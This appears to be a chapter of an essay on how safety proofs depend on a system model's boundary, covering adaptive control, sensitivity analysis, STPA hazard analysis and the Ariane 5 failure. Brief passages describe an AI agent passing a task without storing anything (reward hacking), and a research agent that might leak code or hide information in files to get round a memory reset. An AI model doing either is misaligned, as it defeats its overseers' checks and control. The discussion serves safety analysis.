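An adaptive controller adjusts its own settings while it runs, but a proof that it is stable can still depend on an accurate model of the system's structure. In the late 1970s, researchers proved that several such controllers were stable by assuming that the designer knew certain facts about this structure, including the system's *relative degree*, which roughly describes how directly the output responds to the input. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms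 in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, objected that every physical system has fast dynamics that the model omits, and that these make the assumption false.

Adaptive controllers can become unstable when their models omit some dynamics, because of the way they learn. Such a controller multiplies its error by a measured signal and sums the products over time to set its parameters. If the error and the signal oscillate at the same frequency, the products can have a nonzero average, and the parameters then grow without limit. The part of the loop that sets the parameters therefore has infinite gain, so the small-gain theorem can't guarantee stability, however small the omitted dynamics are.

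In one simulation, the real system differed from the model by a fast, well-damped component that only slightly changed its response to slow signals. The controller had a constant target of 2, and the measured output included an oscillating disturbance of size 0.5. The output seemed to settle, but one of the controller's parameters kept drifting until the system became unstable. A smaller disturbance only delays the instability. Rohrs and colleagues found that the delay varies with the inverse square of the disturbance's size, so a disturbance a tenth as large takes a hundred times as long to cause instability. An operator could therefore see good performance for a long time while the controller drifted towards failure.

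Part of the trouble was that a constant target provides only enough information to determine one parameter. The controller adjusts two, so they can drift together along a line of combinations that fit the data equally well.

### How the field responded

Engineers began to design controllers for a whole set of possible systems instead of a single model. In one approach, H-infinity control, they minimise the largest gain across all frequencies, aiming to design a controller that passes tests like the one above.

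For adaptive control, a timeline by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) shows a series of modifications to counteract the instabilities, followed much later by designs with guaranteed margins. Engineers can stop adapting the parameters when the data are uninformative, add test signals to make the data more informative, or confine the parameters to a fixed region. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, use a smooth version of this confinement to prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear systems whose states the controller can measure.

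*Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (Li, 2026) extends such guarantees to nonlinear models, including neural networks. The omitted part of the dynamics may be as large as $\delta(1 + s)$, where $s$ is the size of the recent inputs and outputs. If $\delta$ is below a threshold, the system stays stable, and the omission adds at most a constant times $\delta^{4/(p+2)}$ to the tracking error, where $p$ is the number of adjustable parameters.

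This bound is weak for large models. With 98 parameters the exponent is 0.04, so making the omission 10,000 times smaller lowers the bound by only 31 percent. A larger network may fit the real system better, but Li notes that it can also lower the threshold for $\delta$. Stability here means only that the average squared signal stays bounded, while a dam's owner needs a limit on the highest water level, which is a stronger requirement.

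### Where does the bound come from?

Robust control is the clearest success among the criteria so far. Savage's test for a small world requires the probabilities of the grand world, and causal sufficiency requires a claim about every common cause. The small-gain test requires only the size of the omitted part's effect at each frequency, which engineers can often measure. They apply oscillations at many frequencies, repeat the experiment under different conditions, and choose a $W$ that lies above every measured discrepancy from the model. *Multivariable Robust Control* (Schuster, 2023) illustrates the procedure with calculated rather than measured errors. It compares 27 variations of a simple system with a model that has no delay, and fits $W$ to the differences.

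But a curve that lies above every recorded error may not lie above the unrecorded ones. Suppose the reservoir's engineers measure a delay of half an hour and choose $k=1.9$. Later, debris makes the gate respond an hour late. The true limit on $k$ falls to 1.57, and the swings in the water level double about every five hours until the gate reaches its limits. The engineers could use the test without thinking of debris, but they needed a reason to believe that nothing would delay the gate by more than half an hour.

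Like the causal criteria, the test does nothing about omitted effects such as the flooded campsite.

### Certified neural controllers

Researchers have recently begun to prove similar guarantees for neural-network controllers. Many of their proofs use a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity like energy that falls along every path the model allows until the system reaches its target state. *Hyperlyve* (2026) finds such functions and proves stability within a bounded region for the exact equations it is given. The proof doesn't cover dynamics that those equations omit.

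*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark for verifying a quadrotor drone's controller. The benchmark models the drone's dynamics with a small neural network trained to approximate the usual equations. To apply the result to a real drone, someone would need to bound both the network's error relative to the equations and the equations' error relative to the drone.

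Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, include a bound on unmodelled dynamics in their proof. They train a controller to balance a simulated pendulum, and search for counterexamples during training so the controller can learn from them. The proof allows the torque on the pendulum to differ from the controller's command in any way, by up to 25 percent. It covers a region of starting angles and speeds about ten times as large as an older method could certify with the same allowance. The whole process takes almost two hours, compared with about two seconds for the older method.

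The 25 percent limit has to hold at every instant, so it cannot account for even a short delay. When the commanded torque passes through zero, the limit allows no error, but the delayed torque is not yet zero. Junnarkar and colleagues plan to extend the method to *integral* constraints, which limit the error over a period of time and so can describe a wider range of unmodelled dynamics.

Other work provides guarantees for controllers that learn. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025) restricts each update of a controller so that it preserves a stability certificate, which addresses the kind of drift that Rohrs and colleagues found. *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a policy trained with the guidance of a control Lyapunov function tolerates bounded errors in its model. Both guarantees depend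 on a model or an error bound that someone has to justify separately.

### Nonlinear parts, adaptive parts and people

Zames's theorem doesn't require the omitted part to be linear, so the test with $W$ still works for a nonlinear $\Delta$ whose gain is at most one. *The Necessity of the Small-Gain Theorem for Time-Varying and Nonlinear Systems* proves that for some classes of nonlinear and time-varying errors, a modified gain condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

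A nonlinear part, however, may not have a useful gain. If debris limits the gate to 1.5, the relative error is zero for a request of 1, 50 percent for a request of 3, and 90 percent for a request of 15. To prove that the error stays small, an engineer has to show that the requests stay small. That depends on the level staying near its target, which is what the proof was supposed to establish. Jiang, Teel and Praly (1994) developed a more general small-gain theorem that handles many such cases by letting the amplification depend on the size of the signal.

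An omitted part that adapts may have no finite gain. Suppose software at the upstream dam adapts its settings to the lower reservoir's level in the way Rohrs and colleagues analysed. A small, persistent oscillation at the lower dam could then make those settings drift without limit, even if short tests had shown only a weak response.

People's behaviour is even harder to describe with a gain. The upstream operator can release a large flow in response to a rumour, and residents may take years to respond to a new dam. An experiment that measures people's reactions may also change them. Where a physical limit caps what people can do, as the small upstream gate does, the proof can treat their actions as a bounded disturbance and needs no gain for them.

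## How strong would a hidden influence have to be to overturn the conclusion?

Control engineers can protect a design against dynamics they haven't modelled if they can put an upper bound on the size of the effect. Statisticians often have no such bound for the causes missing from their data, so they use *sensitivity analysis*. They calculate how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn a conclusion, then ask whether a cause that strong could plausibly exist.

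### Smoking and a hidden factor

In the 1950s, several studies found that smokers got lung cancer far more often than non-smokers. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a genetic trait might incline people to smoke and also give them cancer, in which case smoking itself could be harmless. Researchers couldn't make randomly chosen people smoke, and they couldn't measure every difference between smokers and non-smokers.

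Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, in *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959), asked what such a hidden factor would have to look like. Suppose smoking has no effect, and a factor X multiplies the risk of cancer by $k$. If a share $p_1$ of smokers and a share $p_0$ of non-smokers have X, the smokers' risk divided by the non-smokers' risk is

$$\frac{1+(k-1)\,p_1}{1+(k-1)\,p_0}.$$

When X is more common among smokers, this ratio never exceeds $p_1/p_0$, however large $k$ is. Zwahlen (2009) reports in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* that the observed ratio was about 9 for smokers in general and about 60 for heavy smokers. To explain the ratio for heavy smokers, X would have to be at least 60 times as common among them as among non-smokers, so at most one non-smoker in 60 could have it. Nobody had proposed such a factor, and Cornfield and colleagues thought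 it very unlikely that anyone would.

They hadn't ruled out the possibility that the studies had missed some factor. But to dismiss the result, a critic now had to suggest a factor strong enough to explain it, rather than just point out that one might be missing.

### The E-value

Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, proved a more general bound that allows any number of hidden factors of any kind. It uses two ratios. The first, $a$, compares how common the hidden factors are among exposed and unexposed people, taking whichever combination of factors gives the largest ratio. The second, $b$, is the largest ratio by which the hidden factors can change the risk of the outcome. If the observed risk ratio is $\mathrm{RR}$, the true one is at least

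$$\mathrm{RR}\Big/\frac{ab}{a+b-1}.$$

To explain away the whole effect, the fraction $ab/(a+b-1)$ has to be at least as large as $\mathrm{RR}$. If $a$ and $b$ both equal $x$, this means $x^2/(2x-1)\ge\mathrm{RR}$, and the smallest $x$ above 1 that satisfies it is

$$x=\mathrm{RR}+\sqrt{\mathrm{RR}\,(\mathrm{RR}-1)}.$$

The *E-value* is the smallest risk ratio a hidden factor would need to have with both the exposure and the outcome to account for the whole observed association. In one early study of smoking and lung cancer, the observed risk ratio was 10.73, so the E-value is about 20.9. If a hidden factor had a risk ratio of 10.73 with both smoking and lung cancer, the true risk ratio between them would still be at least 1.91.

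If one of the two links is weaker than the E-value, the other has to be stronger. Suppose old gates jam three times as often as new ones, which gives an E-value of 5.45, and an engineer suspects that this is only because old gates are more common on rivers full of debris. If such rivers are four times as common among dams with old gates as among those with new ones, they would have to raise the risk of a jam ninefold to account for the whole difference.

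Ding and VanderWeele's "Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions" shows how to calculate how strong hidden factors would have to be to explain away an effect, and the calculation assumes nothing about those factors. But concluding that the real hidden factors are weaker than that does require an assumption, as Ding and VanderWeele acknowledge.

Many researchers never assess how strong a hidden influence would have to be to overturn their conclusion. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* (VanderWeele and Mathur, 2020) describes a sample of 69 papers from journals that had also published E-values. Of those papers, 52 apparently didn't discuss unmeasured common causes at all.

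The statistician Paul Rosenbaum developed a similar method for matched comparisons. The analyst assumes that something hidden may make the odds of treatment differ by a factor of up to $\Gamma$ between two subjects with the same measured characteristics. The analyst then raises $\Gamma$ until the conclusion fails.

Suppose engineers match 20 pairs of similar dams, each with one old gate and one new gate. Exactly one gate in each pair has jammed, and in 18 pairs it was the old one. If age makes no difference and nothing hidden affects which dams have old gates, the chance that the old gate jammed in at least 18 pairs is about 0.02 percent. With $\Gamma=2$ the chance could be as high as 1.8 percent, and with $\Gamma=3$ as high as 9 percent. By the usual 5 percent standard, a hidden factor that doubles the odds would not overturn the conclusion, but one that triples them could.

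### Comparing hidden variables with measured ones

Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, measure the strength of a hidden variable by how much variation it explains. Their example is a survey about Darfur, in western Sudan, where government aircraft and a militia attacked villages in 2003 and 2004. People injured in these attacks scored 0.097 higher on a 0-to-1 index of support for peace. A sceptic might say that people near the centre of a village were more likely to be hurt, and may have had different attitudes anyway.

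The *robustness value* is the share of variation that a hidden variable would have to explain, both in who was injured and in attitudes, to reduce the estimate to zero. It counts only variation that the measured variables leave unexplained. Let $f=t/\sqrt{\mathrm{df}}$, where $t$ is the estimate divided by its standard error and $\mathrm{df}$ is roughly the number of people minus the number of variables. The robustness value is

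$$\tfrac12\Bigl(\sqrt{f^4+4f^2}-f^2\Bigr).$$

In the Darfur survey, $t$ is 4.18 and $\mathrm{df}$ is 783, which gives a robustness value of 13.9 percent. A hidden variable that explained that share of the remaining variation in both injuries and attitudes would reduce the estimated effect to zero, and one that explained 7.6 percent of both would make it statistically insignificant. A hidden variable that explained all the remaining variation in attitudes would need to explain only 2.2 percent of the remaining variation in injuries to reduce the effect to zero.

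Cinelli and Hazlett judge whether 13.9 percent is a lot by comparing the hidden variable with gender. The bombing was indiscriminate, but the militia singled out women for sexual violence, so gender was arguably the strongest influence on who got hurt within a village. A hidden variable as strong as gender would explain about 12 percent of the variation in attitudes and 1 percent in injuries, and accounting for it would leave 77 percent of the estimated effect. Accounting for one three times as strong would leave 32 percent. *Sensitivity of weighted least squares estimators to omitted variables* (2025) uses part of the same data and also concludes that the result would hold despite a hidden variable as strong as gender.

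This kind of comparison, called *benchmarking*, is easy to get wrong. Cinelli and Hazlett simulated a treatment with no effect and a hidden variable exactly as strong as a measured one. Their regression omitted the hidden variable and estimated an effect of 0.5. By an informal benchmark, adjusting for the hidden variable would reduce the estimate only to 0.31, but it would actually reduce it to zero. The treatment was a common effect of both variables, so holding it fixed made them look related and distorted the measured variable's apparent strength. Cinelli and Hazlett's bound corrects for this.

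The answer also depends on how one defines relative strength. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) notes that many definitions exist, each leading to a different robustness check. In one application from *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous* (2022), the conclusion could fail once hidden variables were about 3 percent as important as the measured ones. When the analysis also limited the hidden variables' effect on the outcome, this threshold rose to 54 percent.

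Cinelli and Hazlett reject any universal threshold for a good robustness value. They also warn that researchers can make a result look safer by choosing a weak variable as the benchmark. An engineer could do the same by promising that no hidden cause affects the gate more than its paint colour, which barely affects it.

### How much error can a proof absorb?

The original reservoir proof assumes that the inflow is at most 2 and that the gate can release 3. Suppose hidden causes add up to $e$ to the inflow and take up to $\ell$ off the gate's capacity. When the level is above 95, it still can't rise if the gate can release at least as much as the largest inflow, which means

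$$e+\ell\le 1.$$

Debris can therefore reduce the gate's capacity by a third before the guarantee fails. A storm that adds 0.6 to the inflow and also cuts the gate's capacity by 0.6 would exceed the margin, although neither effect would do so alone.

A proof is more vulnerable to hidden causes than the smoking studies were. Fisher's genetic trait could explain the data only if it was strongly linked to both smoking and cancer, whereas debris can invalidate the reservoir proof by affecting the gate alone.

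### Errors that add up

An engineer who can't limit the size of a model's errors may still be able to estimate how often they occur. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. Suppose someone has proved that a system meets its specification for $n$ steps, and there is reason to believe that the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step. The system then meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

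$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, this is about 0.99 for ten thousand steps but 0.37 for a million. A million steps take 114 years at one step an hour, as at the reservoir, but 17 minutes for a system that makes a thousand decisions a second.

The formula holds only if $\varepsilon$ limits the chance that the model goes wrong at each step *given that it has been right so far*. A limit on the average error rate isn't enough. A model that fails exactly once in every million steps has an average error rate of one in a million, but it has no chance of getting through a million steps without an error.

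The formula can also be too pessimistic, since a model can be wrong without anything bad happening, as when the gate jams during a drought. But the formula counts only violations of the written specification, so even with $\varepsilon=0$ the controller could flood the campsite every summer if the specification doesn't forbid it.

### When the whole analysis may be flawed

A per-step error rate suits new errors that can arise at any time. The reservoir model, however, lacked the gate's true capacity from the start. For flaws like this, it is more natural to estimate the probability that the whole analysis is unsound.

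Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that this probability can matter much more than the risk that an analysis calculates. Let $r$ be the calculated risk of a catastrophe, $q$ the chance that the argument behind it is flawed, and $s$ the chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall risk is then

$$(1-q)\,r+q\,s.$$

If a report puts the risk at one in a billion, that figure is only $r$. Suppose $q$ and $s$ are both one in a thousand. The second term is then one in a million, so the total risk is about a thousand times the reported one. If the report had put the risk at 10 percent, adding the second term would hardly change it.

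One in a thousand may be too low an estimate of the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in top journals. They also examine a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven. The analysis put the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year, but reaching that figure took about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 percent.

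The collider analysis had a gap. Part of the case for safety was that cosmic rays constantly cause similar collisions without destroying the Earth. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody could observe the destruction of their own planet, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. The conclusion still held, because their corrected analysis put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

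Ord and colleagues say an argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. A proof checker removes almost all the risk in the calculations. But if each of the three has one chance in a thousand of failing, perfect checking reduces the total risk only from about 0.3 percent to 0.2 percent. The model failed in Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. Its designers understood the underlying theory but left out a reaction of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

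The hardest number to estimate is $s$, the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea what it is for particle colliders. They also consider the objection that the same reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, because nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world. They reply that there is no plausible mechanism, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause disaster. This reply doesn't work for the reservoir, where a blocked gate in a storm is an ordinary mechanism.

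A second argument can greatly reduce the risk if it is independent of the first. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Running two verifiers on the same world model doesn't make the proofs independent, because both miss whatever the model omits.

### A search for the gaps

Benchmarking is useful only if hidden variables resemble the measured ones. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) notes that, according to the literature, there is no inherent reason to assume that bias from observed variables indicates bias from unobserved ones. In the smoking studies, at least, the hidden variables had not been selected for their ability to mislead epidemiologists.

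An optimiser that searches for ways to reach a target selects for policies that exploit gaps in the model. Suppose one candidate policy in a million exploits a gap that makes it look better than it is. An engineer who picks a single policy without searching has a one-in-a-million chance of picking such a policy. A search through a million independent candidates has a 63 percent chance of including at least one, and the optimiser will tend to choose it because it scores well. The AI agent that built a key-value store without storing anything had found a gap of this kind.

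An $\varepsilon$ estimated from ordinary operation may therefore be far too low for an optimised system. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate, because a stand-in for harm may track it well in normal situations but fail once a system optimises for the stand-in. The same reasoning applies to the world model.

The margin $e+\ell\le1$ is more robust than a probability because it depends on limits on how much the inflow and the gate can change, not on how often they change. Searching through more policies therefore doesn't weaken it. But it fails if the system can push the inflow or the gate past those limits, for instance by persuading the upstream operator to release more water.

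### Who supplies the error rate?

Dalrymple and colleagues' formula requires "reason to believe" that $\varepsilon$ is small, but doesn't specify who should provide it. That reason could come from a record of past operation. To show with 95 percent confidence that $\varepsilon$ is below one in a million, engineers would need about three million steps without an error. At one step an hour, that would take more than 340 years, and the result would hold only if the future resembled the past. Engineers would also learn little about the gate's full capacity from records of ordinary operation.

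The other source is expert judgement. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) notes that using robustness measures usually requires judging directly how large the biases could plausibly be. The people who build a system may know it best, but they have a stake in the answer. Ord and colleagues warn that modellers who hope for a particular result tend to reach it.

It is better to calculate how large $\varepsilon$ could be before the guarantee becomes unacceptable, as Cornfield and colleagues did for the hidden factor in smoking. Outsiders can then ask for evidence that the real error rate is lower. Suppose the dam's owner wants a 99 percent chance of no overflow in fifty years, or 438,000 hours. The formula gives that guarantee only if $\varepsilon$ is below about one in 44 million, or one model error in roughly 5,000 years. No dam has records that long, so the evidence would have to come mainly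 from physical limits on the river and the gate.

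## How do safety engineers decide where the system ends?

Before a system is switched on, safety engineers try to find the ways it could cause harm, a task they call *hazard analysis*. They have to draw a boundary around the system every time, whether or not they have a theory of relevance. One of their methods, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has an explicit rule for drawing it, explained in the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018).

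Older methods mostly look for parts that might fail. STPA treats safety as a control problem, because harm can also occur when every part works as designed. In Washington State, for example, a rental company fitted its cars with a device that disabled them if they moved while the engine was off. When the cars travelled by ferry, the ship's motion set off the device, and nobody could drive them ashore.

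### Losses and hazards

The analysis starts with *losses*, which are outcomes that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. At the reservoir, these might be injuries, damage to the dam or other property, and a shortage of stored water.

The analyst then decides what belongs to the system. Leveson and Thomas find it most useful to draw the boundary around whatever the designers have "some control" over. The gate, sensor, controller and stored water are therefore inside the reservoir system, while the rain and the campers are part of its environment.

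A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss under some set of worst-case conditions in the environment. If a nuclear plant releases radioactive material, the wind may determine whether anyone dies. Engineers can't control the wind, so they treat the release as the hazard. Likewise, aircraft designers can't control bad weather but can build an aircraft to withstand it, so they treat an aircraft suffering the effects of bad weather as the hazard.

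The reservoir has three main hazards: water flows over the top of the dam, the dam releases more water than the river below can hold, and the reservoir runs dry. The second hazard covers the campsite even if the analyst doesn't know about it, because in the worst case somebody is beside the river. Inverting this hazard into a constraint gives the release limit of 2.5 that the original specification lacked.

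But the analyst will find this hazard only if somebody has listed harm to people or property outside the dam as a loss. Leveson and Thomas put loss of life or injury first in their sample list, so a careful analyst would probably include it. However, they also let management, regulators or customers define the losses, and their example stakeholders are users, producers, customers and operators, which leaves out the campers. If the dam's owner lists only damage to the dam and lost water, the analyst has little reason to consider people downstream, because every later result has to trace back to a listed loss.

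### Commands and how they go wrong

Next, the analyst draws a *control structure*, a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands running down and feedback running up. At the reservoir, human operators supervise the automatic controller, which commands the gate. Each controller has a *process model*, its assumptions about the state of whatever it controls. The automatic controller's process model includes the assumption that the gate releases as much water as commanded, but its only feedback is the water level. The diagram makes it easy to see that the controller gets no measurement of the released flow, which a gauge below the gate would provide.

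The analyst then considers four ways each command could be unsafe. For a command to release 3 an hour, the results might look like this.

| Type of unsafe command | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it | It requests only 1 when the level is 100 and the inflow is 2 | Overflow |
| The controller gives it | It requests 3 when the river can hold only 2.5 | Flood downstream |
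| The timing or order is wrong | With an inflow of 2, it waits more than five hours after the level reaches 95 | Overflow |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | It keeps requesting 3 through a drought | Empty reservoir |

Leveson and Thomas say these four categories are provably complete. Their claim covers the ways a command can be wrong, but the analyst still has to think of the circumstances that make it wrong.

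The last step is to write *loss scenarios*, which explain why a controller might give an unsafe command, or why a safe command might not work. In one of the handbook's scenarios, an aircraft's brakes engage correctly, but the wheels slide on a wet runway and the aircraft doesn't slow down. Similarly, the reservoir's controller might request 3 and the gate might open fully, but only 1.5 comes out. The handbook's prompts include disturbances from the environment, so an analyst may think of debris. Even an analyst who doesn't think of debris has a reason to ask how little water the gate might pass, and the proof needs only a lower bound of 2 on that flow.

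STPA can therefore reveal both the debris and the campsite, although omissions are easier to find when the analyst already knows what they are. It is less suited to finding purely physical connections. Leveson and Thomas note that a control structure doesn't usually show how close components are to each other or how fire could spread between them. Water seeping in from a neighbouring lake is neither a command nor feedback, so it would have no arrow in the diagram. The analyst would have to think of it in STPA's last step, as a disturbance.

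### Where older methods draw the line

In *fault tree analysis*, the analyst starts from one known accident or failure and works backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it. The branches end at events the analyst chooses to treat as basic. *Failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA) works forwards from each component's possible failures to their effects on the whole system. In a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), a team examines how the system might deviate from its intended design, for instance through "no flow" in a pipe.

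| Method | What sets the boundary | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | The chosen accident and the events treated as basic | Harms that nobody chose to start from |
| FMEA | The list of components | Combinations of causes, and harm without a failure |
| HAZOP | The intended design | Harm that the intended behaviour causes |
| STPA | The designers' control and the listed losses | Purely physical influences, and losses that nobody listed |

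All three older methods could find the debris, which could appear in a fault tree for an overflow, as a gate failure in an FMEA, or as "less flow" in a HAZOP. The flooding of the campsite is harder to find because it happens when every component is working and the flow is what the designers intended, and it doesn't cause an overflow.

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes another weakness of FMEA, its restriction to single causes. An analyst who considers a storm's effects on the inflow and on the gate separately may find each acceptable, even if together they exceed the reservoir proof's margin.

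### Does STPA find more?

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared three of these methods using 21 students, most of whom had little experience of safety analysis. The students worked in three groups of seven, and each group used every method once, on a different system each time: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. The averages were as follows.

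| Method | Share of all reported safety requirements | Share of requirement types covered | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 |
| Fault tree | 23% | 40% | 88 |

STPA took longest but produced the most requirements, both in total and per minute. The shares in the first column add up to 100 percent because Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided each method's requirements by the total for all three. The experiment therefore can't show how many requirements all three methods missed, which is what someone choosing a boundary needs to know. Each average also comes from only three group reports.

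Other results are less favourable to STPA. Sulaman and colleagues compared it with FMEA on a car's collision avoidance system and concluded that the two gave similar results. This was a qualitative study of a single system.

In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson, who originated STPA, calls a study by Jamal and colleagues at a fertilizer plant the most scientific comparison of STPA with HAZOP. Separate expert teams analysed the plant's carbon dioxide removal system without knowing about an accident that happened after it started running. The HAZOP team recommended 436 actions but missed the need to cut off a gas supply when another unit shut down, which contributed to a hydrogen fire. Even a long list from experts can therefore lack an important item. The study doesn't show how often HAZOP fails, because the plant had already had an accident that its HAZOP didn't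 predict.

The handbook claims that in every evaluation, STPA found all the scenarios the older methods found and many more. Leveson now acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP exist, and that many of the published ones used simple systems and inexperienced STPA teams. The evidence supports using STPA alongside the older methods, but not relying on it to find every scenario.

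### Who is affected but not consulted?

Under STPA's rule, the boundary depends on what designers control. The systems thinkers C. West Churchman and Werner Ulrich saw drawing a boundary as a value judgement. According to *Critical Systems Heuristics*, an introduction to Ulrich's work, Churchman held that a systems approach begins when you first see the world through someone else's eyes.

Ulrich argues in *A Mini-Primer of Boundary Critique* (2018) that whether a professional's claim is valid always depends on which facts and values people consider relevant. He adds in *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics* (2022) that boundaries are partial in two senses, since they include only part of the world and serve some people better than others. The reservoir's original boundary was partial in both senses because it left out the valley, which suited the dam's owner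 better than the campers.

Ulrich's *boundary critique* is a way to make such judgements explicit, partly by asking who is affected by a decision but has no say in it. Ulrich and Reynolds, in a chapter also called *Critical Systems Heuristics*, distinguish judgements about what is the case from judgements about what ought to be. The dam's designers may correctly say that they don't control who camps by the river. But if we ask what they ought to control, the answer might include a warning siren, which would move the boundary.

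Becker argues in *Critical Systems Thinking and Design* that the most important boundaries are usually implicit, such as those that determine who can speak about an issue and what counts as valid knowledge. Campers may have noticed that the river rises dangerously fast, but their reports won't help if the engineers accept only gauge readings as evidence.

An engineer could object that a hazard analysis has to produce requirements somebody can carry out. Consulting more people won't give the designers control over the wind, and a hazard nobody is responsible for may never get fixed. This is a good reason to assign hazards according to control, but we still have to decide whose losses to count. Ulrich's question belongs in STPA's first step, before anyone has settled the list of losses.

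Ulrich also says that no methodology can determine the right answer to a boundary question, and that the choice is "a question of legitimacy rather than of validity". This is plausible for the campsite, where people have to decide whose safety the specification should protect. It is less plausible for the debris, which would still block the gate even if everyone affected agreed through a fair process to leave it out of the model.

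### Applying STPA to frontier AI

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) analysed a scenario in which an AI company uses a language model agent for its own research. The company doesn't know whether it can trust the agent, which might send secret code to outsiders. Mylius drew the boundary around the company, including its staff, monitoring models and files. The internet was outside it, and the analysis didn't address how safeguards are designed and tested before deployment.

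Mylius identified unsafe control actions such as staff possibly waiting too long to shut the agent down after an attempted theft. Another was that the agent might store information in the company's files to get around a reset of its memory. Even if the files and the reset both worked as designed, the agent would still have access to information the reset was meant to remove, so an analyst who looked only for failed components could easily miss the problem. Mylius concluded that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss, and suggested using it to check or complement AI companies' existing safety measures.

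All six losses in the analysis were the company's own: intellectual property, research productivity, reputation, money, legal compliance and operating capacity. Mylius noted that a full analysis might also consider other stakeholders' losses, such as damage to national security. Without those, harm to the public counts only if it also causes one of the company's losses.

Language models can also help carry out hazard analyses, which raises the question of whether the analysis tool belongs inside the boundary. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool. The controllers are the language model, the software that validates and votes on its answers, the gate that controls what gets exported, and the engineer on call. The hazards include a report that goes out with unresolved errors and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. A safety proof that AI helped write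 could have similar problems, even if the world model describes the dam perfectly.

In the study, a group of frontier models also ran the tool on its own design. This is a useful check, but a model that misses a type of hazard at a dam may also miss it in the tool.

### Responsibility, not irrelevance

STPA's boundary rule divides responsibility by specifying which hazards designers have to prevent, whatever the environment does. Leveson and Thomas define the environment as things outside the system whose behaviour can affect the system's state. The rule therefore doesn't identify which variables are irrelevant. For example, the reservoir proof depends on the inflow, which the designers don't control.

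A world model therefore has to cover more than what an STPA counts as the system. The hazards can supply the safety specification, but the model also needs the parts of the environment that affect those hazards and limits on what those parts can do. STPA's worst-case conditions work like a nondeterministic model, because the analyst doesn't have to say how likely they are.

Engineers also have to limit which worst-case conditions they consider. In the worst case, someone is wading in the river below the dam, and even a release of 1 might sweep them away. Leveson and Thomas avoid forbidding everything by not counting a state as a hazard if the system needs to be in it to do its job. For example, they don't treat flying as a hazard for aircraft. But somebody still has to decide which releases the dam needs to make and which risks to waders are acceptable, and knowing what the designers control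 isn't enough to decide this.

Dividing responsibility can also leave gaps. The rental company controlled its cars and the ferry operator controlled its ships, but the problem came from the combination of the two.

For AI, the main difficulty is that a system may influence much more than its designers control. At the dam, the designers can use the gate to limit the flood, so they don't need control over the valley. An AI agent with internet access can affect computers and people all over the world. Its designers can still prevent some harms at the point where its outputs leave the company. For example, one of Mylius's hazards is that the agent sends sensitive data to outsiders, and the company can try to block this without predicting what the outsiders would do with the data. This works less well for an AI system that gives advice, because the advice has to reach people to be useful.

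## Which accidents came from a boundary drawn too narrowly?

Accident investigators often record what the engineers analysed, what they left out, and who decided to leave it out. The reservoir example showed two ways a boundary can fail, by omitting a cause (debris) or an effect (the campsite). Real accidents show two more. One is feedback through something outside the model, as when an upstream operator adjusts releases in response to the lower reservoir's level. The other is an assumption carried over from another setting, as when a dam owner moves a verified controller to a river with larger floods and keeps the old proof.

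### Software from an older rocket

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the two units that measure the rocket's orientation and movement. The units' design and software were almost the same as on Ariane 4, the earlier rocket they were taken from.

Part of that software aligned the units before lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that the ground crew could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature, but the engineers kept it because they didn't want to change software that worked.

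The engineers had looked for calculations that could produce a number too large for the computer to store. They found seven variables at risk but protected only four, to limit the computer's workload. They reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. One of these depended on horizontal velocity and could not exceed its limit on Ariane 4's trajectory. But Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the variable passed 32,767, the largest value its 16-bit format could hold.

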